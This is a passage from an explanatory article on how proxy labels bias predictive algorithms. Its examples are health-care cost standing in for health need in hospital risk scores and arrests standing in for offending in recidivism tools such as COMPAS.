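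Under the formula, adding Z increases the error whenever C is less than half of V, including in cases the rule doesn't cover. A feature can therefore increase the error even when it correlates with the proxy and the intended outcome in the same direction, if its correlation with the intended outcome is weak enough.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation of neighborhood policing. Arrests in two periods depended on people's offending and on how heavily police patrolled their neighborhood. One model predicted later arrests from earlier arrests alone, and another also used neighborhood. The model that used neighborhood always predicted arrests better, but the model without it predicted offending better when neighborhood had little effect on offending.

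In the equations, every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and policing has a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests. If neighborhood has no effect on offending, then among people with the same past arrests, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with later arrests and −0.06 with later offending. The two covariances have opposite signs only while neighborhood's effect on offending is below about 0.09. But the smaller model predicts offending better until that effect reaches about 0.38, because until then policing's covariance with later offending is less than half its covariance with later arrests.

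Purely random error doesn't cause this problem. If the proxy equals the intended outcome plus an error unrelated to any feature, the expected error is the same for everyone. Predicting the proxy is then the same as predicting the intended outcome plus a constant, so extra information generally helps. A detection rate of 30% everywhere doesn't cause the problem either, because it lowers all the scores by the same factor.

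Applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the intended outcome, which is usually unknown. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with 25,918 felony cases from an American county, because they had data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out neighborhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

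A more direct test of the idea used health data that contained both costs and later diagnoses. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy. Two models were trained to predict cost, one with 150 features and the other with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic details. At every program size tested, the 128-feature model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

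Dropping a feature limits the damage from a flawed target but doesn't fix the target. Without neighborhood, the two men with three arrests get the same score, although one is likely to commit 7 offenses and the other 4.5. If analysts knew the detection rates, they could use neighborhood to correct the scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting data on the intended outcome where possible, for at least a small sample of people. Otherwise, analysts can simulate the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and check whether the choice of features changes.

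### Whether to use proxies at all

Supporters of proxies can point out that the alternatives have flaws too. Without a model, an institution would rely on fixed categories or on its staff's discretion, and categories are often proxies themselves. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, for example, American authorities gave priority to older people partly because age predicts the risk of death. A perfect measure may also never become available, since nobody can observe need or job performance directly.

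Sometimes the recorded outcome is what the program is meant to change. An insurer that wants to control spending has good reason to predict cost. New York judges were supposed to consider only missed court dates, which are in the files. The same prediction can mislead when someone uses it for a different purpose, such as choosing the sickest patients by predicted cost.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that models predict better than people. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) objects that the terms of this comparison determine its result. Predictions are judged by how well they do on average and can use only machine-readable data, so the best possible predictor is by definition a statistical rule.

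The choice of outcome can also bias comparisons between people and models. *Ground(less) Truth* points out that people often judge a broader outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, while researchers score them against the proxy label. If that label is hospital admission, a nurse who correctly identifies a gravely ill patient would be scored as wrong if the patient never reached the hospital. So a model that predicts admissions better than nurses do may not be better at recognizing need.

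Wang and colleagues go further and argue that many such predictions shouldn't guide decisions at all. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they identified 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. They raise seven objections:

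- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision
- the target may not match the aim
- the training data may not match the people affected
- social outcomes are hard to predict
- error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes can't fix
- people can't effectively contest the results
- people change their behavior to get a better score

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to justify a system before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterward. As alternatives, they suggest simpler models, public categories like those for vaccines, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

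The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, it was only partial or circumstantial on all seven points. Wang and colleagues also deliberately chose systems with serious consequences. Their findings support asking the seven questions about any new system, but don't show that every system will fail them. They accept that some may pass, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

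A central disagreement is over how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. In 2015, Jon Kleinberg and several economists argued that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, replies that they found no real example of such a decision. A later paper by Liu and colleagues, including Wang and all three of Wang's coauthors, suggests a possible example. A program in Los Angeles predicts which people are likely to become homeless and offers them money. If the money works extremely well for nearly everyone at risk, finding the people at risk is enough.

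The economists' main example was hip and knee replacement. Some patients die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. The economists estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of recipients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. Wang and colleagues object that for each futile operation avoided, nearly four patients would wait because of a wrong prediction. That ratio leaves out the patients who would get the operations instead. The proposal is an improvement only if they gain more from surgery than the original recipients lose by waiting, and a prediction of death doesn't measure that.

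## Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programs like the imaginary hospital's, which give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use risk scores to help choose who gets the care. The companies that sell these scores often train them to predict the cost of a patient's care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used to score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

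### How the hospital used the score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65.

The model's features came from one year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

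The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to consider whether the program would help.

Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works. This team had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so it could compare the scores with both spending and illness.

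### Accurate about cost and wrong about health

The score was well calibrated to cost for both races. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs, the label the model was trained to predict, would have found few problems.

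Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those with scores above the 97th percentile, so the score might even have seemed to favor them.

The medical records, however, showed that Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Their average on a blood test for long-term sugar levels was 0.6 percentage points higher, which Obermeyer and colleagues calculate would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

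The score could predict cost accurately and still be wrong about health because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each extra condition added $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient would need about 0.9 more conditions than a White patient to reach the same cost. A model that predicted cost perfectly would then give both patients the same score.

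This gap appears only in comparisons of equally sick patients. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2). The gap shrinks to $1,144 when the comparison holds constant which illnesses patients have as well as how many, so differences in the type of illness explain only part of it.

Everyone in the study was insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time away from work and children. They also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' attitudes. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital's Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency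 visits and dialysis, which would fit with illnesses going untreated until they become serious.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a condition usually appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Coots, Linn and colleagues describe the same problem for diabetes in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. A model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever told someone they have diabetes would underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. Including the results of a blood test given to everyone in the label would largely avoid this.

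At the hospital, this weakness probably makes the racial gap look too small. If doctors miss more illnesses among Black patients, the true difference at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition. The blood test results support the finding without relying on recorded diagnoses, but are available only for patients whose doctors ordered a test.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

To express the bias as places in the program, the team simulated a selection in which Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. It started with everyone above the 97th percentile and followed these steps:

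1. Take a White patient from above the threshold and a Black patient from below it.
2. Compare how many active chronic conditions they have.
3. If the White patient has fewer, give the place to the Black patient.
4. Repeat with further pairs until the two patients at the margin are equally healthy.

The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. About 288 of every 1,000 places would go to a Black patient instead of a healthier White one.

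This figure measures the size of the gap, but it is too high to use as a forecast of what a better score would do. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict. It also moved places only from White patients to Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the threshold could never gain one. When the team trained its own model to predict illness, again without using race, 26.7% of the patients in the top group were Black.

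### One hospital, three labels

That model was part of an experiment on the choice of label. The team trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, and the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

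| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the third model as with the first. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified using any of the three labels.

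Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable because the program was partly meant to reduce spending. But such programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants those savings should therefore care more about avoidable cost than total cost. Patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of that cost, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and more of them were Black. Even the patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for nearly as much avoidable cost as those selected by the total-cost model.

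The choice of prediction target matters more to an insurer that wants to forecast total spending. The top group selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the total-cost model's top group.

### What the doctors changed

The hospital based enrollment only partly on the score, so doctors had a chance to correct it. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. The team compared this with simulations that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each percentile of the score but chose them differently.

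| How patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each percentile | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The actual enrollment choices were hardly different from random ones. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the enrolled group would have had nearly twice as many of the active conditions. Choosing by predicted health alone, without the original score, would have made the group 29.2% Black.

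Enrollment depended on the doctors' judgment, but also on which clinic patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Some doctors may also have chosen patients they expected to benefit over sicker patients they thought would not. Whatever the reasons, having a person review the scores did little to reduce the bias.

### The manufacturer's test and the regulators' letter

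The team then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same sample, features and training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. (A summary by Chicago Booth, one researcher's business school, gives 86%, which doesn't match these counts.) This measures how much the new label narrowed the mismatch in the company's data, but not how many more Black patients received care or whether their health improved.

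*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) describes the original fault as a mismatch between target and proxy rather than model bias in the usual sense. Developers often try to make a finished model fairer by adjusting its scores until they are equally accurate for each group. This would have changed very little here, because the scores already predicted cost about equally well for both races.

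The product was Impact Pro, sold by a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). New York's financial and health regulators told the company in a letter that October to show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It said the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

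The company was right about the cost predictions, as the study had already found. But the regulators objected to using past spending to decide who needs care, and testing the accuracy of cost predictions can't resolve that objection.

### Keeping the cost label but dropping past costs

A hospital that can't obtain a better label may still be able to choose better features. Using a synthetic version of this hospital's records, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a cost model did better without past costs and demographic details as features.

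The commercial score suggests why this works. It predicted cost accurately for both races without using race, even though Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Other features must therefore have helped the model predict which patients would receive less care than their illnesses called for. Past spending is probably one of them, because it reflects how much treatment a patient usually gets as well as how ill the patient is. A model given only current health data can't identify these patients as easily, so it ranks people more by illness.

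The test removed past costs, age, sex and race at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Its measure of need, a count of chronic diseases, also depends on patients having been diagnosed.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

An expert's judgment can also be a flawed label. Black patients with arthritis report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same severity grade. Researchers developed the standard grading scale decades ago in white British populations, and it may miss physical damage that matters in other groups. Doctors who rely on it could therefore attribute the extra pain to something outside the knee, such as stress.

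To test this, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 other patients.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%.

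The network's only input was the X-rays, so it must have detected signs of pain in them that the grade leaves out. It might have inferred patients' race from the images and used that to predict pain, but it also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, so race is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The training sample mattered as well as the label. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologist's grade did, while networks trained on mixed samples of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

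Using the network's predictions in place of the grade could change who is considered for a knee replacement. If surgeons required both severe pain and severe damage, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers had no data to show whether those patients would benefit from surgery. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network used.

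### Care programs since 2019

Cost and hospital use remain common prediction targets. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) reports that programs in Medicaid, the public insurance system for people with low incomes, typically select 3% to 5% of members using scores that predict future costs or visits to hospitals and emergency departments. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* (2023) reports that organizations caring for Medicare patients combine algorithms with records of past use and doctors' referrals, and that little is known about how efficiently these methods find the right patients.

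Some checks for bias still use cost as the standard. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes a Medicaid model whose developers compared predicted and actual costs for each racial and ethnic group. The commercial score would have done well on that comparison. The developers also compared error rates for predicted hospital and emergency visits, and retrained the model without race. These checks are useful for testing the model's predictions, but visit and cost records leave out care that patients needed and didn't get.

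Another approach is to compare possible labels before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a measure called AEquity on the data released with the 2019 study. AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the data), half of them Black and half White. A small pilot like this takes much less work than building three complete models, but it can only choose among labels that someone has already collected.

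Researchers have broadened what heart disease risk scores predict. Coots and colleagues describe an early score that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A later set of equations added stroke but still left out heart failure. The American Heart Association has since released the PREVENT equations, which include heart failure.

A more complete label doesn't necessarily lead to more treatment for the group whose needs the old one left out. By one estimate, switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than White adults. Coots and colleagues point out that the previous equations overestimated risk in every racial group, so some of these people may not have needed the drugs. PREVENT also dropped race as an input, so the change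 in eligibility isn't due to the new label alone.

### Need and benefit

These repairs all bring the label closer to illness, but none measures whether a program helps. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. They describe such programs as widely considered effective, but *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (2018) calls the evidence mixed. If a program does little for its patients, excluding people from it does them little harm, even when the selection is biased.

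Some health systems have tried to predict directly how much patients will benefit, an approach called "impactability" modeling. Community Care of North Carolina, which serves more than 1.6 million Medicaid members, redesigned how it selects patients to use this approach. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, developed a benefit score from the records of an earlier program and used it to select patients for a new one.

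How such a score defines benefit matters as much as how a risk score defines need. If benefit means money saved, patients who receive little care may again rank low, because there is little spending to reduce. Measuring benefit in years of life has a similar problem. Coots and colleagues discuss a model that recommends lung cancer screening according to the years of life a person would gain. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute partly to differences in income and in where people live. The model may therefore predict a smaller gain for a Black patient even when screening would find the same cancer.

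## Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Judges, parole boards and probation officers use recidivism scores, which estimate how likely a person is to offend again. No record covers every offense, so developers have to use a proxy target. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tools usually predict one of three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest within a set period such as two years, or a new arrest for a violent offense within such a period. Courts record missed dates directly, but the other two outcomes use an arrest as a stand-in for an offense.

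Most of these tools also use past arrests or convictions as features. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, the difference can distort both the label and the features.

### From an offense to an arrest

An offense leads to an arrest only if three things happen in turn.

1. The police learn of the offense. A victim or witness reports it, or officers discover it themselves, as with drunk driving and drug possession.
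2. They identify a suspect, which is harder when the victim didn't know the offender.
3. An officer decides to arrest the suspect instead of issuing a fine or a warning.

Groups can differ at every step, depending on how readily residents call the police, where officers patrol, how hard detectives work on a case and what officers decide on the spot. Sending patrols to places with many past arrests can also start the feedback loops described above.

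A national survey of victims, cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), found that only about two in five violent incidents in 2019 were reported to the police. If half of those led to an arrest, police would arrest someone for one violent offense in five.

A recidivism label covers a period instead of a single offense, which somewhat reduces the relative effect of unequal policing. Suppose police make arrests for 20% of offenses in one city and 10% in another, and the chance of arrest is independent for each offense. People who offend once in two years are twice as likely to be arrested in the first city. For people who offend five times in that period, the chances are 67% and 41%. The relative difference is therefore largest for people who offend rarely.

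### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a risk tool sold by Northpointe, now called Equivant. According to the news organization ProPublica, it scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. COMPAS had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Among defendants who were later charged again, it had given low scores to White defendants more often than to Black defendants.

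Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes Northpointe's argument that Black and White defendants rated high-risk were re-arrested at similar rates, and that the AUC was about 0.69 for both groups.

Both sides could be right. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and have balanced errors only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the outcome is equally common in both. Suppose a tool scores every defendant at either 20% or 60%, and both scores are exactly right in both groups.

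| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 300 | 600 |
| Score of 20% | 700 | 400 |
| New arrest | 320 | 440 |
| False positive rate | 120 of 680 (18%) | 240 of 560 (43%) |
| False negative rate | 140 of 320 (44%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |

Nobody in group B has a misleading score, but people in group B who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to have a high score as people in group A who stay out of trouble.

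This argument was about which measure of fairness to use, and everyone applied their measure to the same label. ProPublica deliberately adopted the developer's two-year benchmark and counted new arrests. The proof holds for any outcome, but its main example also treats recidivism as "future arrest". Nobody in the exchange had data on offending, so the base rates that made the two kinds of fairness incompatible were rates of re-arrest. (A later test of what else COMPAS scores capture, its discriminant validity, appears below.)

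*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a separate error in how ProPublica processed the records. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to those with one, so the dataset, which researchers still use widely, contains too many people who were rearrested.

### Drug and traffic offenses

Studies find that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for the same conduct where police mostly discover offenses themselves. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova note that police arrest Black Americans for drug offenses at more than twice the rate of White Americans, although surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures that put Black people at 29% of drug arrests and about 12.5% of illegal drug users. These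 figures imply nearly three times as many drug arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else, but the number of users doesn't show how often or where people use drugs, and the arrests include those for selling.

Zilka and colleagues used a national survey in which people reported both their conduct and their arrests. Among men who admitted to drug offenses or drunk driving, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to have been arrested. The comparison avoids police files but depends on honest answers, and such surveys can miss people who are in jail or homeless.

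Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues put traffic offenses in the same category. This matters for the COMPAS dispute because ProPublica's main measure of recidivism included misdemeanors as minor as driving with an expired license.

### Violent offenses

Police usually hear of violent offenses from victims, and in records of these offenses the racial difference in arrests is reversed. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues studied about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

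| Offense | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates within each area, but the rates differed by 15 percentage points when the two areas were combined.

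Suppose each city had 1,000 assaults and, within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at the same rate. Memphis, where arrests are rare, would have 61% of the Black offenders and 20% of the White offenders. The combined arrest rates would be 37% for Black offenders and 48% for White offenders. Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. It had 36% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by White offenders, and its arrest rate was less than half that of the rest of the state.

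Place doesn't explain the whole gap, because some of it remained within individual police agencies, and in South Carolina it was large both in cities and in surrounding areas. The victim's race seems to matter as well. Arrests were most common when the offender and victim were both White and least common when both were Black. When they were of different races, arrest rates hardly depended on which of them was Black, except for robbery.

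Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues discuss several explanations. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Agencies may also record incidents differently from one another, and some places require an arrest whenever someone reports domestic violence. The team tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model that included the weapon, injuries and other details, but the result changed with the mix of cases. For simple assaults on Black victims, for instance, a White offender appeared less likely to be arrested than a Black one. The team therefore draws no causal conclusion about race.

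A risk tool trained on records from both cities would underestimate the risk of people who resemble Memphis offenders, because someone who commits one assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to get a new arrest as someone who does the same in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk of people likely to commit rape, since only about a quarter of reported rapes in the study led to an arrest.

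### Whether arrests for violence are nearly unbiased

Many researchers now test recidivism tools against violent arrests only, because they consider these the fairest measure available. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues summarize the supporting evidence. Victims' descriptions of offenders in national surveys show roughly the same racial makeup as arrest records, police have less discretion over serious violence than over drugs, and several earlier studies found lower arrest rates for Black offenders.

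The survey comparison is the strongest of these points because victims answer whether or not they called the police. However, it concerns national totals, while a score is about an individual. Two groups can have the same average arrest rate even if people in Memphis and Nashville face very different risks of arrest. Violent arrests may therefore be good enough for comparing two races across the country but still be a poor label for predicting who will offend.

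The FBI data can't settle the question either. They include only incidents known to police, and those with Black victims are generally more likely to be known, which could offset some of the lower arrest rate. The data record most Hispanic people as White, and Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues excluded incidents with several offenders or victims. The data also lack identifiers for tracking one person across offenses, which a recidivism label requires.

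### How much hidden offending would change a finding

Nobody can count the offenses missing from the records, but analysts can calculate how many it would take to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for COMPAS. They call people who offended again without a new arrest "hidden recidivists". To simplify the calculation, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants are complete, so all the hidden recidivists are White.

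They first asked whether the disparities ProPublica found would disappear if both races reoffended equally often. For the rates to be equal, 12% of White defendants would have to have reoffended without being arrested. In the data, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% for White defendants and a false negative rate of 48%. If 400 of 1,000 White defendants had a new arrest and another 120 reoffended without one, the true error rates would depend on the scores of those 120 people.

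| White defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 23% | 48% |
| If 52% of hidden recidivists had high scores | 16% | 48% |
| If 23% of hidden recidivists had high scores | 23% | 55% |

In the second row, hidden recidivists have high scores as often as recorded ones do. Some apparent false positives are then correct predictions, so the White false positive rate falls further below the Black rate. In the third row, the hidden recidivists' scores resemble those of people without a new arrest, and COMPAS misses even more White offenders than it seemed to. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova prove that hidden offending can't narrow both gaps at once. Equal rates of offending would therefore not have refuted ProPublica's charge against COMPAS, and would have made the disparities larger for most possible scores of the hidden recidivists.

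A small number of hidden recidivists could also undermine Northpointe's defense. If they made up 7% of White defendants, COMPAS would fail a standard test of equal calibration whatever their scores, and 4% could be enough for some distributions of scores. In another version of the test, 20 people would be enough if they all had a score of 8. That is a worst case, chosen because the recorded rates for the two races already differed most at that score. When the team required the hidden recidivists to be more spread out, 30 were needed.

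Undetected offending can also make a fair tool look unfair when it is judged by arrest records. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a score that overestimated White offenders' risk of re-arrest. The score would be calibrated for reoffending if police had missed 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total. Correcting it to match the arrest records would lower White offenders' scores and might introduce a bias.

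All of these calculations assume that the extra hidden offenders are in the White group. That is reasonable for drug offenses, but the figures for robbery and assault suggest the opposite could be true for those crimes. A general re-arrest label mixes both kinds of offense, so an auditor should run the calculation under each assumption.

### Estimating offending from surveys

Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the missing offenses instead of assuming a number. They started with the court records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, and used the published formulas to calculate four risk scores for each person. They then matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense. At this stage, Black people's scores were slightly higher.

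To add the unseen offenses, they used national surveys to estimate the share of each group's offenses that led to arrest, relying on people's own reports for drugs and drunk driving and on victims' reports for violence and theft. They then divided each group's arrests by this arrest rate to estimate its offenses. If a group has 20 arrests for an offense and an arrest rate of 10%, its members committed about 200 such offenses, with 180 of them missing from the files. They assigned the missing offenses at random within each group, weighted toward people with more past arrests, and matched people again on the new totals.

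| Risk score | Black–White gap, matched on arrests | Black–White gap, matched on estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are percentages of each score's full range, not differences in the chance of reoffending. They grow because the tools treat a longer arrest record as a sign of higher risk, even when two people have committed the same number of offenses and police have caught one of them more often. The team found no consistent increase for Hispanic people, but had too little survey data on them to conclude much.

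The arrest rates used in the study determine the direction of this result, so the useful finding is its size. The size changed little when the team varied how it distributed the missing offenses among Black and White people. The bigger weakness is that national arrest rates may not apply in Harris County, given how much Memphis and Nashville differ. The study also compares people with similar pasts and doesn't test how well the scores predict future offending.

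Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the research on race and arrest and found that most tests of risk assessment tools effectively treat arrests as an unbiased record of crime. They write that biased arrest records could bias a tool in several ways, but that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias results.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

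Developers can constrain a tool to treat groups more equally, for instance by requiring it to rate the same share of Black and White defendants as low-risk. Critics say that this reduces public safety, because the tool will then recommend release for more people whom police later arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the critics are measuring the loss of safety with a biased label. If arrests overstate the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that makes the tool less accurate at predicting arrest could still make it more accurate at predicting offending.

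The reasoning is sound when its premise holds. In the earlier example of two groups that offend equally often but face different detection rates, giving both the same scores would correct the error. But the same arrest records could also result from one group offending twice as often, in which case equal scores would be wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could "overcorrect or undercorrect", and say it does not reduce safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

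The argument therefore depends on the size and direction of that bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that judges want to predict violent crime, but the clearest evidence of bias against Black people concerns drug offenses. In the FBI data, Black offenders have lower arrest rates for robbery and assault. If those rates hold for all such offenses, the arrest records would contain no bias against Black defendants, so equalizing predictions of arrest would not correct one.

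They do cite evidence that covers other crimes, including a review of many studies in which officers were more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. That review concerns only the last of the three steps, the officer's decision about a suspect, while an arrest label reflects all three. Its finding could hold even if police solve fewer crimes against Black victims. They also cite a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger for an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offense. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues describe that study's results quite differently. By their account, incidents with Black offenders led to fewer arrests overall, and when Black and White people offended together, the Black offenders were only slightly more likely to be arrested.

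Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that Black people don't commit more violent crime once researchers account for poverty, neighborhood and policing. Accounting for poverty helps explain why offending differs between groups, but it doesn't show whether arrest records match actual offending, which is what Beck and Blumstein were trying to establish.

Their own experiment doesn't fill the gap. Using 60,789 COMPAS scores, they estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19% compared with otherwise similar people. They say they accounted for criminal history, but it isn't in their list of variables. Because COMPAS relies on criminal records, some of the difference may come from past arrests. They also report that a standard model amplified the bias in its training data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high rating in the data and 2.7 times as likely in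 the model's predictions. The label in that test was the COMPAS score, so the result shows what happens when a model imitates COMPAS, not whether COMPAS exaggerates a bias in arrests.

When they imposed equal shares of low-risk ratings and compared the results with re-arrests, the constrained model achieved equality by rating almost everyone low-risk.

| | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
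| Rated low-risk by the ordinary model | 403 of 621 | 541 of 623 |
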